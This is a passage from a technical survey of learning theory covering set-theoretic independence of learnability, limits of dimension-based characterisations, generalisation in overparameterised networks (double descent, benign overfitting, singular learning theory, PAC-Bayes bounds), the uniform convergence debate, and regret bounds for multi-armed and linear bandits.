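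If the real numbers have the k-th uncountable size for some finite k, Alice needs k + 1 points. If their size is larger than all of these, no fixed number of points is enough, and the class is not learnable. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. Further work showed that it also cannot settle whether the real numbers have one of these sizes, and therefore whether the class is learnable.

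This result rules out any dimension of finite character, meaning one for which finitely many points and rules are enough to prove that the dimension is at least d. All the dimensions above have this property at a given scale. Two models of set theory can contain the same real numbers and the same finite sets, yet the class can be learnable in one and not in the other. Every such proof in one model also exists in the other, so a dimension of finite character would have the same value in both and cannot characterise this kind of learning.

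The example is artificial. The learner can be any mathematical function, computable or not, and it has to return a finite set because otherwise it could return the whole interval. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, prefers "independent" to "undecidable", which usually means that no algorithm can answer a question. Independence also occurs in problems closer to ordinary classification. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) constructs a class of yes/no rules with VC dimension 2 for which ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that a deterministic learner can learn from positive examples alone and return a rule from the class.

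In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the outcome of the option it chose. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) proves that no dimension of finite character characterises bandit learnability, even among classes whose learnability ZFC can prove.

### Learning a distribution

*Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2023) gives a negative result for a more common problem, without relying on unprovable statements. In this problem, the learner has to estimate an unknown member of a class of distributions from independent draws. The error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

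Suppose a distribution produces 0 with probability 1 − η and otherwise a random member of an unknown set A of numbers between 1 and N. A learner that always answers "0 with certainty" has an error of η without any data. To reach an error of η/8 with probability at least 6/7, a learner has to learn a good part of A, which takes at least N/4 draws. With η = 0.08 and N = 4 million, reducing the error from 8% to 1% therefore takes at least a million draws.

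We can combine infinitely many such families, letting η shrink to zero and N grow as fast as we like. The combined class is still learnable because, for any target error, the families with small enough η are all close to "0 with certainty", and the rest contain only finitely many distributions in total. But the number of draws needed can grow faster than any chosen function as the target error shrinks.

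Suppose a whole-number dimension d bounded the sample size from above by a function f_d(ε). Let g(k) be one more than the largest of f_1(1/k), …, f_k(1/k). For every k above 8, we include in the class a family with η = 8/k and N = 4(g(k) + 1), so reaching an error of 1/k takes more than g(k) draws. The class is learnable, so it would have some dimension d, but for each of these k that is at least d, it would need more than f_d(1/k) draws. So no such dimension can exist, however we define it. This contradiction cannot arise for yes/no rules, because the sample size for every learnable class grows like 1/ε or 1/ε², and only the factor d varies.

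Lechner and Ben-David also ruled out a weaker kind of characterisation, one that only separates learnable classes from unlearnable ones. Suppose a class is unlearnable exactly when it meets every condition on a countable list, such as "shatters d points" for every d, and finitely many members of the class are always enough to prove that it meets a given condition. Let H_k contain all the distributions with η = 1/k, for every N. No amount of data gives an error below 1/(8k) for H_k, so H_k is unlearnable and meets every condition. For each k, we take finitely many members of H_k that prove condition k, and we combine all of these into one class. The combined class meets every condition, so by our supposition it is unlearnable. Yet for any target error, all but finitely many of its members are close to "0 with certainty", so it is learnable.

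The same construction works for real-valued functions. It does not contradict the theorem on fat-shattering, because that theorem uses a separate dimension for each scale. Dimensions of this kind also work for functions that assign each input a probability distribution over finitely many labels. In *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions*, Dhanakshirur and Tewari (2026) show that a class of these functions is learnable if and only if a combination of the fat-shattering and Natarajan dimensions is finite at every scale.

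*Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable* (2026) reports that no neat characterisation is known of which classes of distributions are learnable. It nevertheless proves that every learnable class can also be learned under differential privacy, which limits how much any one observation can influence the result. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) considers learners that may give any of several acceptable labels. It proves that even a separate dimension for each scale is not enough to determine which classes are learnable in this setting, because a learnable class and an unlearnable one can have the same values at every scale.

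## Do dimension-based bounds survive models with more parameters than data?

The bounds so far are useful only when the number of examples, n, is well above the dimension. Many neural networks have far more parameters than training examples and still predict well. Each unit in a network takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it, adds a constant and applies a simple function. The most common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights and constants are the parameters. Training usually adjusts them by stochastic gradient descent, a long series of small steps that each reduce the error on a few examples.

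### The VC dimension of a network

The region-counting argument for polynomial rules also works for ReLU networks. For fixed inputs, each weighted sum in a layer is a polynomial in the parameters as long as no unit in the earlier layers switches between zero and positive, and the polynomial's degree rises by at most one per layer. Warren's theorem limits the number of regions into which each layer cuts the parameter space, and multiplying these limits bounds the number of labellings. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* to prove that a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers has a VC dimension of order at most WL log W.

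They also constructed networks whose VC dimension is of order WL log(W/L), so the upper bound is nearly the best possible. Much as the sine rule stored labels in the digits of its only parameter, these networks store labels in q parameters of m binary digits each, and their layers extract the digits. One version has q + 32m + 2 parameters and shatters qm points. With m = 100 and q = 3,200, a network with 6,402 parameters and 503 layers has a VC dimension of at least 320,000. Unlike the sine rule, a network of fixed size can extract only a limited number of digits, so its VC dimension is finite.

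Dimension-based bounds cannot give a useful guarantee for networks of practical size. Suppose a class has a VC dimension d of 1.6 million, about the number of parameters in a small image classifier. The lower bound (d − 1)/(32ε) implies that some distribution requires about 500,000 examples for an error ε of 10%, which is ten times the 50,000 in a standard training set for such classifiers.

### Networks that fit random labels

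A worst-case bound might still be too loose for the networks that people train. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this with CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. They replaced every label with a random one and trained standard networks on these labels without changing the training settings. The table gives their results without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights. Every network in it classified more than 99% of its training images correctly, whether the labels were original or random.

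| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 10.61% |

Random labels can't be predicted, so the last column is close to the 10% that guessing achieves. But a generalisation bound must also hold for random labels, because they are a legitimate distribution. If a bound depends only on the class of networks, the sample size and the training error, it has the same value for both kinds of label. For Inception, that value must be at least about 90% to hold for random labels, so it can't explain an error of 14% on true ones. The VC bound and any bound based on the Rademacher complexity of the whole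 class are of this kind. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class fits random labels, and here it is close to its maximum of 1.

The parameter count also does not predict how the networks rank by test accuracy. Inception and the network with three hidden layers have similar numbers of parameters, but their test accuracies differ by 33 percentage points.

Explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, doesn't account for the good results. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on the weights raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels without explicit regularisers and about 90% with them. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR10 labels, test error rose gradually with the share of wrong labels, so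 the networks learned the remaining pattern while memorising the wrong labels.

Zhang and colleagues proved that even a modest two-layer ReLU network, with 2n + k parameters, can memorise any outputs on n distinct inputs of k numbers each. To build one, we first choose k weights that turn each input into a single score, with no two scores equal, and sort the inputs by score. Each of n units then subtracts its own constant from the score and applies the ReLU, with the i-th constant just below the i-th score. The first input activates only the first unit, so we set that unit's output weight to give the first output. The second input also activates the second unit, so we set the second unit's weight to give the second output, and so on. For 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each, this construction uses 102,352 parameters.

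### An effective dimension for regression

Linear regression with many inputs shows how a large parameter count can be harmless. Inputs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Let v_j be the variance of the inputs along the j-th direction (an eigenvalue of their covariance matrix). Ridge regression minimises the average squared training error plus μ times the sum of the squared coefficients. This multiplies the least-squares coefficient in direction j by v_j/(v_j + μ), which is close to 1 if v_j is much larger than μ and close to 0 if v_j is much smaller.

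The noise in the fitted coefficients shrinks by the same factor. For fixed inputs, Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *Random design analysis of ridge regression*, give the expected excess error as

Σ v_j β_j² (μ/(v_j + μ))² + σ²D/n, where D = Σ (v_j/(v_j + μ))².

The first sum is the error from shrinking the true coefficients. The second term is the least-squares error σ²d/n with D in place of d. D is an effective dimension, and a direction whose coefficient ridge regression shrinks almost to zero adds almost nothing to it. D equals d when μ is zero and falls as μ grows.

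Suppose a program predicts a message's reading time from 1,000 numbers and is trained on 1,000 messages. Ten directions have variance 1 and the other 990 have variance 0.001. Least squares fits the training data exactly and has an excess error of σ². With μ = 0.01, the ten strong directions contribute 9.8 to D and the 990 weak ones 8.2, so D is 18 and the noise adds only 0.018σ² to the excess error. If σ = 1 and only the ten strong directions have nonzero coefficients, all equal to 1, shrinking adds another 0.001. If all 1,000 coefficients are 1, however, shrinking adds 0.82. The low effective dimension helps only if the weak directions matter little for the prediction.

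### Double descent

Unlike ridge regression, most of Zhang and colleagues' networks had no explicit penalty. Plain linear regression can also do well without one. When there are more inputs than examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and a natural choice is the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. The test error of this method often rises as inputs are added, until their number reaches n, and then falls again. A 2019 paper by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent.

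The effective dimension explains both the peak and the second fall. For random inputs, *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023) gives the same formula as for fixed inputs, with two changes. The penalty is larger than the chosen μ, and the noise term is divided by 1 − D/n, so it becomes σ²D/(n − D), which grows without bound as D approaches n. With more input variables than examples, the larger penalty stays positive even if μ is zero, so the minimum-norm solution behaves like ridge regression.

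For example, suppose there are 100 training messages and ten useful inputs with variance 1, and we add p useless inputs with a tiny variance and true coefficients of zero. Up to 100 inputs in total, D is the number of inputs. Beyond that, the data fix 100 directions. The ten useful inputs account for ten, and the other 90 are spread over the p useless inputs, each with a shrinking factor of 90/p. The useless inputs therefore contribute p × (90/p)² = 8,100/p to D, and this contribution falls as p grows.

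| Inputs in total | Effective dimension D | Excess error, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 |
| 110 | 91 | 10 |
| 200 | 53 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 10.8 | 0.12 |

With 10,000 inputs, the program fits all the noise in the training data and still predicts reading times for new messages almost as well as if it had used only the ten useful inputs. Fitting the noise causes errors in the coefficients of the other 9,990 inputs, but those inputs barely vary, and the errors mostly cancel on a new message. They don't cancel on the training messages, where the program reproduces the noise exactly. If we drew new reading times for those same messages, its excess error would therefore be σ² however many inputs it had.

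Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that such curves don't contradict the older view that error first falls and then rises with complexity. They re-examined the experiments of Belkin and colleagues on methods other than neural networks. For decision trees, the original plot first adds leaves to a single tree. Once that tree is fully grown, the only way to add parameters is to average over more trees, which changes the model in a different way. The second descent begins where the plot switches from leaves to trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier or later.

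In regression, adding inputs adds fitted coefficients only until the number of inputs reaches n, the number of training examples. Curth and colleagues proved that beyond this point the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to compressing the inputs to n well-chosen combinations, without using the outcomes, and then applying least squares. Extra inputs improve the combinations. When the researchers plotted error against an effective number of parameters, the curves returned to the traditional U shape. They did not examine deep networks.

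### When fitting the noise is harmless

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out in general when the minimum-norm solution predicts nearly as well as the best linear rule. They sort the directions by variance and set apart the k strongest. The remaining directions have an effective rank

R = (Σ v_j)² / Σ v_j², with both sums over j > k.

R equals the number of remaining directions if all their variances are the same, and is smaller if a few of them dominate. The theorem chooses k as the smallest number for which the sum of the remaining variances is at least a constant times n times the largest of them. Up to constants, the excess error due to noise is then

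σ² (k/n + n/R).

The first term is the usual error from learning k coefficients. The second is the error from fitting the remaining noise, and it is small only if R is much larger than n. In the example with 10,000 inputs, k is 10 and R is 9,990, so the formula gives 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, close to the 0.12 in the table. The theorem also gives a lower bound of the same form, so fitting the noise adds substantial error unless there are many weak directions.

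A third condition is that the sum of all the variances is small compared with n, because otherwise the solution shrinks the useful coefficients too. Suppose all 10,000 inputs had equal variance and useful coefficients. With 100 examples, the solution would shrink every coefficient to about 1% of its true value. The noise would add only about 1% of σ² to the error, but the solution would lose 99% of the signal. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) separates the harm done by fitting noise from the failure to learn the signal. It compares the solution that fits the data exactly with the best-tuned ridge regression, and gives conditions under which they are almost equally good, whether or not either has learned anything.

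These conditions require the variances to fall slowly enough for R to be large, but fast enough for their sum to stay small. With infinitely many inputs and a fixed distribution, very few patterns of decay satisfy both. If the j-th variance is 1/(j^α ln^β(j + 1)), Bartlett and colleagues showed that overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1. With finitely many inputs, the conditions are much easier to meet. Even if the original variances fall exponentially, adding a little independent noise to each input is enough, provided that the number of inputs grows faster than n and the total added variance grows more slowly than n without being exponentially small. So in this setting, good prediction from an exact fit to noisy data requires a large number of parameters.

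### Parameters that give the same function

Networks are also redundant in a way that linear regression usually isn't, because many parameter settings compute exactly the same function. This makes them singular models, for which the coefficient d/2 in BIC can be too large. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces it with a learning coefficient λ, which is at most d/2.

The learning coefficient describes how fast the volume of good parameter settings shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. In a regular model the loss is roughly quadratic near the minimum, so these settings fill an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε. The volume is then proportional to ε^(d/2). In general, for small ε,

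V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, a whole number, is the multiplicity.

The model y = abx + noise shows how λ can be smaller. It has two parameters, a and b, but only their product affects the prediction. Suppose both lie between −1 and 1, the true slope is zero, and x and the noise both have variance 1. The excess log-loss is then ½(ab)², which is below ε when |ab| is less than t = √(2ε). The settings that satisfy this form a cross around the two axes, and integrating gives their share of the square:

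t (1 + ln(1/t)).

For t = 0.01, this is 5.6% of all settings. In a regular model with two separate slopes, y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise, the good settings form a disc of radius t, which covers 0.008% of the square. Reducing t to 0.001 lowers the product model's share to 0.8% and the regular model's to 0.00008%. Since t is proportional to √ε, the learning coefficient of the product model is ½, with multiplicity 2, whereas d/2 is 1. If the true slope is not zero, the good settings form a thin band around a curve on which ab is constant, and the learning coefficient is still ½ but the multiplicity is 1.

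The penalty in the marginal likelihood is λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n instead of (d/2) ln n. For 10,000 observations and a true slope of zero, the penalty for y = abx is 2.4 nats, compared with 9.2 under BIC. Bayesian prediction, which averages over parameters according to how well they fit, has an expected excess log-loss of about λ/n instead of d/(2n).

For y = abx we could have got λ = ½ by noticing that the model really has one parameter, but this kind of counting doesn't always work. Suppose a network has ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, all linear, so that it multiplies two 10 × 10 matrices. It has 200 weights, but the product has only 100 entries, which suggests a λ of 50. If the true outputs are pure noise, the best weights are pairs of matrices whose product is zero. The largest family of such pairs, with both matrices of rank 5, has 125 dimensions. The loss rises only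 in the remaining 75, and λ is 37.5. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe derived the exact formula that gives this value. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists it among several formulas for particular architectures, and adds an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions.

*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives a case in which removing the redundancy is enough. The networks have polynomial activation functions, and the result concerns singular points of the set of functions a network can compute. Graziani proved that at some of these points λ is exactly half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the network's symmetries, although one would expect it to be lower there. In y = abx, multiplying a by a nonzero number and dividing b by it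 is a one-dimensional symmetry, so for a nonzero slope the same formula gives (2 − 1)/2 = ½.

For large trained networks, researchers have to estimate λ. Training rarely finds the overall minimum of the loss, so they use the local learning coefficient, which Lau and colleagues introduced. It is defined like λ, except that the volume includes only settings in a small ball around a local minimum (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026). The estimator takes random steps near the trained weights and measures how much the loss rises. In experiments, its estimates reflected differences in complexity between networks trained with different methods. But *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) warns that the sampling is not guaranteed to converge and that its results are hard to check without known values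 of λ.

Singular learning theory also suggests why a network might end up with a simple solution. *Patterning* (2026) describes how, among solutions of equal loss, a Bayesian learner with a fixed amount of data favours the one with the smaller λ, because more parameter settings lie close to it. Gradient descent is not Bayesian, so applying this to real networks requires a further argument. The formulas also hold only in the limit of large n, so they do not bound the error at a particular sample size.

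### Short descriptions instead of raw counts

A guarantee at a particular sample size can come from Seldin's "Occam's razor" bound, which divides δ unequally among the hypotheses. If we fix a code before seeing the data and give a hypothesis with a codeword of C bits the share 2^(−C), then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

true error − training error ≤ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

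The description length C ln 2 takes the place of ln|H|. A network with millions of parameters can still have a short description, for instance if most of its weights can be set to zero or rounded to a few values.

Storing Inception's 1,649,402 parameters at 32 bits each takes 53 million bits. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.01, the bound on the error is 19, or 1,900%. To bring it below 100%, we would have to describe the network in about 144,000 bits, or 0.09 bits per parameter. A bound of 10% would require a description of 1,436 bits.

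Unlike a bound based only on the hypothesis class, a bound based on description length can differ between a network trained on random labels and one with the same architecture trained on true labels. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten categories contains all the information in them, so its description must be at least 166,000 bits long on average. The bound on its error is then above 100%, which is consistent with its true error of 90%. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description, and therefore a lower bound.

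PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to continuous parameters. The learner chooses a probability distribution Q over hypotheses and draws one from it for each prediction. A second distribution P, the prior, must be fixed before the learner sees the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average true error − average training error ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n),

where KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q departs from P. If P is uniform over a finite class and Q always picks the same hypothesis, the divergence is ln|H|. For a network, Q can be the trained weights plus random noise. If a weight can vary over its whole prior range without harming the predictions, Q can leave it distributed as in P, and it adds nothing to the divergence. If its value matters to within a hundredth of the range, it adds about ln 100, or 4.6. The bound thus counts parameters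 by the precision they need.

According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained an error bound below 100% in 2017 for a three-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They did so by searching for the distribution Q over the network's weights that minimised the bound. In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues extended such results to large language models, including LLaMA2. These guarantees often apply to an altered network rather than the original. Dziugaite and Roy's covers a network whose weights are drawn at random from Q, and Lotfi and colleagues' covers a version of LLaMA2 with its weights rounded to 2 bits.

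More recent bounds for language models also avoid the parameter count, but they are loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the entries a model uses in a dictionary of internal features. It bounds the log-loss per token (a word or part of a word). By its definition, a bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

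| Model | Calibration samples | Measured loss (bits) | Bound (bits) | Uniform guessing (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The larger model has the better bound, which you would not predict from the number of weights. But even the best of the four bounds is more than twice the measured loss. A loss of 13.60 bits corresponds to narrowing the next token down to about 12,000 equally likely candidates out of 256,000.

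The prior can make a large difference when the learner adjusts only the prompt. There are 50,000^20 possible prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the natural logarithm of that number is 216. With 100 examples and δ = 0.01, the finite-class bound is 105%, which is vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses priors informed by data, which favour plausible prompts. If the chosen prompt had a prior probability of e^(−20), the same calculation would give 35%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives non-vacuous bounds for models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

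### The dispute over uniform convergence

Most of the bounds in this report rest on uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability, training error and true error are close for every hypothesis in a class at once. After Zhang and colleagues' experiment, many researchers tried to save this approach by restricting the class to networks that gradient descent actually finds, usually those whose weights are small in some sense. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that perhaps no such restriction is enough.

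"Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning" includes experiments on five-layer networks trained on MNIST with different amounts of data, updating the weights after every example. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but two well-known bounds based on the size of the weights grew like n^0.68. Four times as much data roughly halved the actual error and made the bounds 2.6 times as large. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values when there was more data. With larger batches of examples per update, the bounds scaled better with the amount of data.

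The paper's theoretical part proves that uniform convergence fails for a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part, which determines the label y (1 or −1), and a noise part of D random numbers with total variance 32, where D is much larger than n. One pass of gradient descent gives a classifier with weights for each part. We multiply its score by y, so a positive result means a correct answer. The signal weights always contribute 4 to this result. The noise weights are the sum of the noise in the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a training example, they overlap with that example's noise and contribute about 32, so the result is about 36. On a new example, the overlap is close to zero and the result is about 4. For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the overlap has a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier errs on only about 4 new examples in 100,000.

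If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input but keep the signal and label, the result on each example becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed data set is just as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small share δ of possible data sets, but the excluded data sets must be the same for all classifiers. If δ is at most ¼, any choice of exclusions leaves at least one data set together with its reversed version. The classifier learned from the first has almost no true error but an error of 100% on the second, so the uniform bound is close to 100%. This is true even if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm can produce and that have a tiny true error.

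Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. It did this well from up to 65,000 examples. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, although they were no less typical a sample than the originals.

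The paper that proves the theorem acknowledges that it covers only two-sided bounds, which also forbid a training error far above the true error, although a learner only needs protection against a training error far below it. The paper adds that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes bounds, are in effect two-sided. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation. The result is also consistent with the theorem that a class of yes/no rules is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. Learnability concerns every distribution, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, whereas the question here is why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

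Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that one can apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a predictor that resembles the learned one but depends less on the details of the sample. In their version of the problem, inputs are strings of bits, and the learner errs only on strings that are exact opposites of training strings. It therefore misclassifies every string in a sample made up of those opposites. The surrogate redraws the first k bits of each training string at random. It has the same average error on new strings as the learner, but it misclassifies any given opposite only if the redrawn bits match, which happens with probability about 2^(−k). For 10,000 strings of 100 bits and k = 30, their bound on the learner's expected error is about 0.01%.

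For minimum-norm regression, the surrogate used by Negrea and colleagues is the solution the learner would have found from noiseless training outcomes. Uniform convergence holds for this surrogate under the same conditions that make overfitting benign. (A first version of the paper claimed slightly weaker conditions, which they corrected after Alexander Tsigler found an error.) This defends uniform convergence only partly. The learned solution has a training error of zero and a true error of about σ², and almost all of that gap comes from the difference in error between the solution and its surrogate. Negrea and colleagues have to calculate that difference directly, as Bartlett and colleagues did.

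Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, restrict the comparison instead to rules with zero training error on the sample at hand. This excludes the problem that Nagarajan and Kolter found, because a classifier that gets the reversed data set wrong doesn't have zero error on it. For Gaussian inputs with total variance T, they proved that every linear rule with zero training error and coefficients of length at most B has an expected squared error of at most about B²T/n. If many weak directions are available, the minimum-norm solution has a length of at most about ‖β‖ + σ√(n/T), where ‖β‖ is the length of the true coefficients. Substituting this for B gives

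(σ + ‖β‖√(T/n))²,

which approaches the unavoidable σ² when T is small compared with n. A refined version treats the k strongest directions separately and recovers the benign-overfitting result. It shows, moreover, that all solutions with nearly minimal length predict well, so that small coefficients are what matters. The guarantee needs very large samples. With the constant the authors state, ten strong directions and δ = 0.01, it requires at least 120,000 examples.

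Neither reply restores the parameter count as a measure of how much data a learner needs. In linear regression, effective ranks have replaced it, though researchers still disagree about how much of the proof can rest on uniform convergence. They also disagree about what to expect for deep networks. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that gradient descent finds a simple decision boundary with many tiny irregularities around the training points, which hardly affect the error but rule out any useful uniform bound. They recommend other tools, such as algorithmic stability, which measures how much the learned rule changes when one example does. Koehler and colleagues know of no reason why tight bounds of their kind should be limited to Gaussian data, but leave other data as an open problem. Neither group proves its expectation for the image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained.

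## Does regret also scale with dimension when the learner chooses what to observe?

In a bandit problem, the learner chooses one of several options, called arms, in each round and sees only the outcome of the arm it chose. Suppose a mail provider is testing K designs for a summary of unread messages. In each round, it sends one design to a user picked at random, who rates it from −1 to 1. The provider doesn't find out how that user would have rated the other designs, so it has to send a design to learn about it, and it gets less reward each time it sends a bad one.

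If tastes stay the same, this is a stochastic bandit, where each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) defines expected regret in this setting as T times the expected reward of the best arm, minus the learner's expected total reward.

In an adversarial bandit, rewards can change arbitrarily between rounds and can depend on the learner's earlier choices. The benchmark is the single arm with the highest expected total over all T rounds. If one arm earns 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, and another does the reverse, the benchmark is T/2, although alternating between them would earn T. The learner also has to randomise, because an adversary that could predict its choice would give that arm 0 and every other arm 1. Infra-Bayesian bandits, which assign each arm a credal set instead of a single distribution, need another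 benchmark.

### Unrelated arms

Suppose the ratings of one design carry no information about the others. The standard algorithm, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), computes for each arm its average reward so far plus a margin of 2√(ln T/m), where m is the number of times the learner has tried it. It then picks the arm with the highest sum. An arm can come out on top because it has paid well or because the learner has rarely tried it. If it really is good, the learner earns a high reward, and if not, its margin shrinks. Kosoy quotes a bound on the expected regret of

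8√(KT ln T) + 3K,

and notes that a variant of the algorithm removes the factor ln T under the root.

No learner can do much better. Suppose one of K arms has an expected reward of Δ and the rest have 0. Telling Δ from 0 takes about 1/Δ² tries of an arm, so finding the best arm takes about K/Δ² rounds. If Δ is √(K/T), this is about T rounds, so the learner spends a large part of its time on the wrong arms and loses on the order of ΔT = √(KT). Kosoy gives the lower bound as √(KT)/10 for every T. This cannot hold when T is below K/400, because the bound would exceed the largest possible regret of 2T, but the rate for large T is unaffected. The best possible regret in the adversarial case is also of order √(KT).

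The regret therefore grows with the square root of the number of arms. If the provider saw the ratings of all designs in every round, the regret would be of order √(T ln K), as we would expect from the finite-class bound. For a million designs, √(ln K) is 3.7 and √K is 1,000.

### Linear bandits

We now describe each design by a vector x of d numbers, such as its length and font size, and assume that its expected rating is the inner product x·θ with an unknown vector θ. This setting is called a linear bandit. Rating one design now also gives information about others, and there can be infinitely many designs. We assume that x and θ each have Euclidean norm at most 1.

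The optimistic algorithm repeats four steps.

1. It estimates θ by ridge regression. With V = I + Σ xxᵀ, summed over the arms chosen so far, the estimate is θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ rx, where r is the reward of the arm x.
2. It forms a confidence ellipsoid, which contains every vector θ′ with (θ′ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ′ − θ̂) ≤ β. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the learner has explored a lot and wide in the others.
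3. For each arm, it finds the highest expected reward that any vector in the ellipsoid allows. It chooses the arm for which this value is highest.
4. It observes the reward and adds the new arm to both sums.

Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback*, analysed an algorithm of this kind. Kosoy quotes their bound as d√(3072 T (ln T)³) + 2. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the bound is over 28 million, although the regret cannot exceed 2 million. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) improved the result by proving that a much smaller ellipsoid is enough.

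Let S be the sum of the chosen arms, each multiplied by the noise in its reward. For any fixed vector u, the quantity exp(u·S − ½ Σ(u·x)²) has an expected value of at most 1 in every round. If we average it over vectors u drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, it becomes exp(½ SᵀV⁻¹S)/√(det V), whose expected value is also at most 1. The probability that this average ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round,

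SᵀV⁻¹S ≤ 2 ln(1/δ) + ln det V.

The ridge penalty adds at most 1 to the distance between θ̂ and θ, measured in the same way. The determinant of V is at most (1 + T/d)^d, as we show below, so the ellipsoid contains θ throughout if

√β = 1 + √(2 ln(1/δ) + d ln(1 + T/d)).

*An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) states the radius in this form.

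### The elliptical potential lemma

Suppose the ellipsoid contains θ. The optimistic value of the chosen arm x_t is then at least the expected reward of the best arm. The regret in round t is therefore at most the gap between the optimistic and the true value of x_t. Both values come from vectors in the ellipsoid, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gap is at most 2√β·w_t, where

w_t² = x_tᵀV_t⁻¹x_t

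and V_t is the matrix V at the start of the round. The number w_t measures how uncertain the learner still is about the arm it chose. The elliptical potential lemma limits how often it can be large:

w_1² + … + w_T² ≤ 2d ln(1 + T/d).

To prove the lemma, we track the determinant of V. Adding x_t x_tᵀ to V_t multiplies its determinant by 1 + w_t². The determinant starts at 1, so after T rounds its logarithm is the sum of the terms ln(1 + w_t²). The trace of V starts at d and grows by at most 1 per round, so it is at most d + T after T rounds. The trace is the sum of the d eigenvalues and the determinant is their product. For a given sum, the product is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so the determinant is at most (1 + T/d)^d. Since w_t² is at most 1, it is also at most 2 ln(1 + w_t²), and summing over the rounds gives the lemma. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear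 Models, with Applications to Bandits* (2024) gives the version for arms of any bounded length and any ridge penalty.

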